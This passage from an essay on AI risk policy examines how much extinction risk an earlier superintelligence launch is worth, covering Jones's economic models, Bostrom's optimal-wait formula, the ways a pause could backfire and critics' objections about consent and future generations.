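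Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), relies on that possibility. If there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys us first, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 100. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years.

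This reply can also count against delay. If AI would end the other dangers, every year without it is another year in which nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity. Suppose those risks amount to 5% a century, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.05 points to avoid making extinction more likely. On the billion-year calculation, the expected loss from that added risk is about 500,000 times the loss from starting a year later. So the best argument for speed on the impersonal view is that AI might protect us from other catastrophes, and Bostrom's maxim would support that argument.

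Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many people. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Future people would then outnumber those alive today by about three to one. Extinction would still be much worse than a count of present lives suggests, but counting future generations would no longer be almost enough to settle the question. The projection excludes digital minds, and Bentham's Bulldog replies that if a vast population has even a 1% chance of existing, the stakes fall only by a factor of 100. That is correct as an expected-value calculation, but it again gives most of the weight to an unlikely outcome.

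Barnett would reject the calculation even if it were right. He argues that if each of 10^23 possible people counts as much as a living person, the eight billion people alive today hardly matter, and he finds any morality with that result ghastly.

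## People alive today: how much risk an earlier arrival is worth

Advanced AI could give people alive today higher incomes and longer lives, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that these two gains justify very different amounts of risk. He imagines an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people switched it on. He calculates the highest risk at which switching it on would still leave people better off on average.

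### Why longer life justifies more risk than income

Extra income matters less to people who already have plenty. Economists use a number, γ (gamma), for how quickly its value falls. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. If γ is 2, the well-being in a year of life is then

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption and today's American average counts as 1. A year at today's average is worth 6 units, and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore improve each year by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement without the risk.

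Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. In Jones's model, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI might halve that rate, raising life expectancy to 200. He also discounts future well-being by 1% a year.

| What AI would bring | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
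| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |

Jones's explanation is that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Cancer and AI would both shorten a person's life by killing them, so someone can rationally accept some risk of being killed by AI for a chance to avoid dying of cancer.

The limits for income alone depend heavily on γ. If γ is 1 and AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, Jones finds that people should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch it on. He considers a γ of 1 unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain death in return for infinite income. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit under other assumptions. With γ at 1.5 and the future discounted by 3% a year, they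 accept a one-off extinction risk only below 0.28%, even if AI raises growth to 30%.

Jones's first paper treats the risk as fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asks what people should pay to lower it if they care only about themselves. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. How much people should spend depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

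Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs because nobody knows the right ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. The result suggests that even people who don't care about distant generations have reason to worry about extinction. It doesn't by itself support a slowdown, since a government can pay for safety research without postponing a cure.

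### Now or never

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom quantifies the exception he made in 2003 for people alive now who might live to benefit. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 if they survive the launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

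(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the prize is 60 years and the limit falls to 33%. Most of the willingness to gamble therefore comes from the hope of ending ageing, and someone who expects AI to bring only ordinary cures should accept far less risk.

### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful model allows for waiting while researchers make it safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of a launch, but some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom finds the best compromise with this formula:

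t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the wait, in years, that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- r measures the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

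If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then g is 0.1, r is 0.105, and the number in brackets is 5.37 times the initial risk. With an initial risk of 5%, the number is 0.27, and the best choice under the formula is to launch at once. With a risk of 20%, the number is 1.07, and the best wait is about 8 months. With a risk of 50%, the number is 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

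In each case where waiting raises life expectancy, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Waiting another year at that point would raise the chance of success by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out. With an initial risk of 50%, waiting until the risk falls to 18.6% raises life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years, although a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

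In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait before launch is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the optimal wait is less than two years.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes an annual death rate of 2.5% so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. But only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual rate, the optimal wait at an initial risk of 20% rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or perhaps 10 after allowing for the aging of today's population. At an initial risk of 5%, launching immediately is still optimal under the formula.

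The average also hides a conflict between age groups. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year would benefit most from an immediate launch if the risk were below about 36%. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. A much longer wait would be better if people gained little from living beyond about 70, but Bostrom thinks that view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it.

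### Discounting, risk aversion and better medicine

Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time. The table gives the recommended waits when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
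| Life is twice as good after launch | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the centuries that people hope to gain are far away, while a failed launch would kill them soon. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

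Risk aversion means that the thousandth extra year is worth less than the tenth. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He uses a mild estimate of this aversion, taken from studies in health economics. Under that estimate, a life of 1,400 years is still worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls only from 97% to 93%. Those studies asked about ordinary lifespans, so applying their results to lives of 1,400 years is a big step.

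Better medicine without superintelligence could matter more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, a treatment will slow age-related decline by 90%. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because people would face no more risk of dying during the wait than they now face in under ten years. The effect is smaller in his more detailed models, where he assumes that safety research makes most of its gains early and that people discount the future.

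Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is. DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, objects that the main results therefore treat the chance of radical life extension by other means as close to zero. Bostrom does give reasons to expect little progress soon, including the time that clinical trials take, and he thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. But even a 10% chance that ordinary medicine would give people the same 1,400 years would raise life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to 176 and lower the now-or-never limit from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance would lower the limit to about 49%.

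### A short pause late

The formula assumes safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks a year of safety research will achieve much more once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system, watch how it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown as they run out of problems they know how to solve. On this view, people would die during a pause before AGI while safety improved slowly, and the same would happen in a long pause afterwards, once progress had slowed.

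In most of his scenarios, the best pause therefore starts when AGI is ready and lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of them, speeding up beforehand is also worthwhile, to reach the productive stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's proposed waits follow a similar logic but would begin before AGI.

Bostrom also models safety tests. Developers start out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and they learn more each time a system passes or fails a test. Their best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In most cases where the initial risk isn't high, this plan leads to a launch within a year or two. The plan only helps if the people in charge are willing to stop when the tests go badly.

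A late pause is hard to carry out for the same reason it would be useful, which is that the system would be at its most valuable. Rivals might also be only months behind. Bostrom is relatively favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses its lead for safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he admits any lead is now small. He thinks two countries that were level might agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the data centres were idle.

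### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits:

- A pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later when it would help. If a call for a pause fails and no disaster follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility.
- Badly designed rules produce paperwork and slow down useful products without making anything safer.
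- Development moves to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret projects. An exemption for national security moves it to the military.
- The campaign draws governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the race between them. Some countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse others of cheating, and a conflict follows.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies respond by playing down the risks and sidelining their safety researchers.
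- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, and people have had no chance to get used to weaker systems.
- The pause causes a recession and makes people more hostile to one another. Meanwhile the world stays exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep it, or a temporary pause becomes permanent.

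He gives no probabilities for these, and they are unlikely to all apply to a single pause. He notes that weak enforcement would drive development elsewhere, while strict worldwide enforcement would make a permanent ban more likely. He also grants that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström is unconvinced and calls Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions readers draw from the paper. Readers can miss the qualification. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, wrote in the headline of his summary that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to decide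 whether to pause.

### What the models leave out

Many people alive today care not only about their own years of life but also about their children having good lives and humanity continuing. Bostrom considers affection between living relatives, and thinks that concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents roughly cancel out. But nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to survive. In the public discussion of the paper, he replied that the person-affecting view is not his full position, and that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who don't yet exist. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

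Even a modest concern for future generations makes the acceptable wait much longer. One commenter suggested asking what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. In Bostrom's first timing model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

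Another critic pointed out that the now-or-never model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, two more than without superintelligence, yet almost everyone would call the second a monstrous crime. The first is arguably even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

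Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, and pointed out that the second event produces extreme inequality. These are fair points, but they mean a rise in life expectancy can't justify a launch on its own. Jones acknowledges a similar limit in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population.

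Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst possible result. They leave out the possibility, feared by several commenters, that AI could make life worse than death for many people, for example if a small group controlled it and used its medical powers to keep victims alive. If a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, each percentage point of this risk counts like two points of extinction risk, and small probabilities would barely move the 97% limit. They would matter far more to someone who thinks extreme suffering outweighs an equal amount of happiness. The shorter waits are also more sensitive to them.

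Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides about his own operation, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too much, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for the chance to live to 1,000, although he cites no survey. Jones gives a reason to worry about who decides. He says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

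A delay also affects people who never agreed to it, and a healthy majority could vote for a wait that dying patients would refuse, so consent can't remove the conflict between them. But asking people would at least show how much risk they would take for a longer life, which Bostrom has to infer from studies of much smaller choices.
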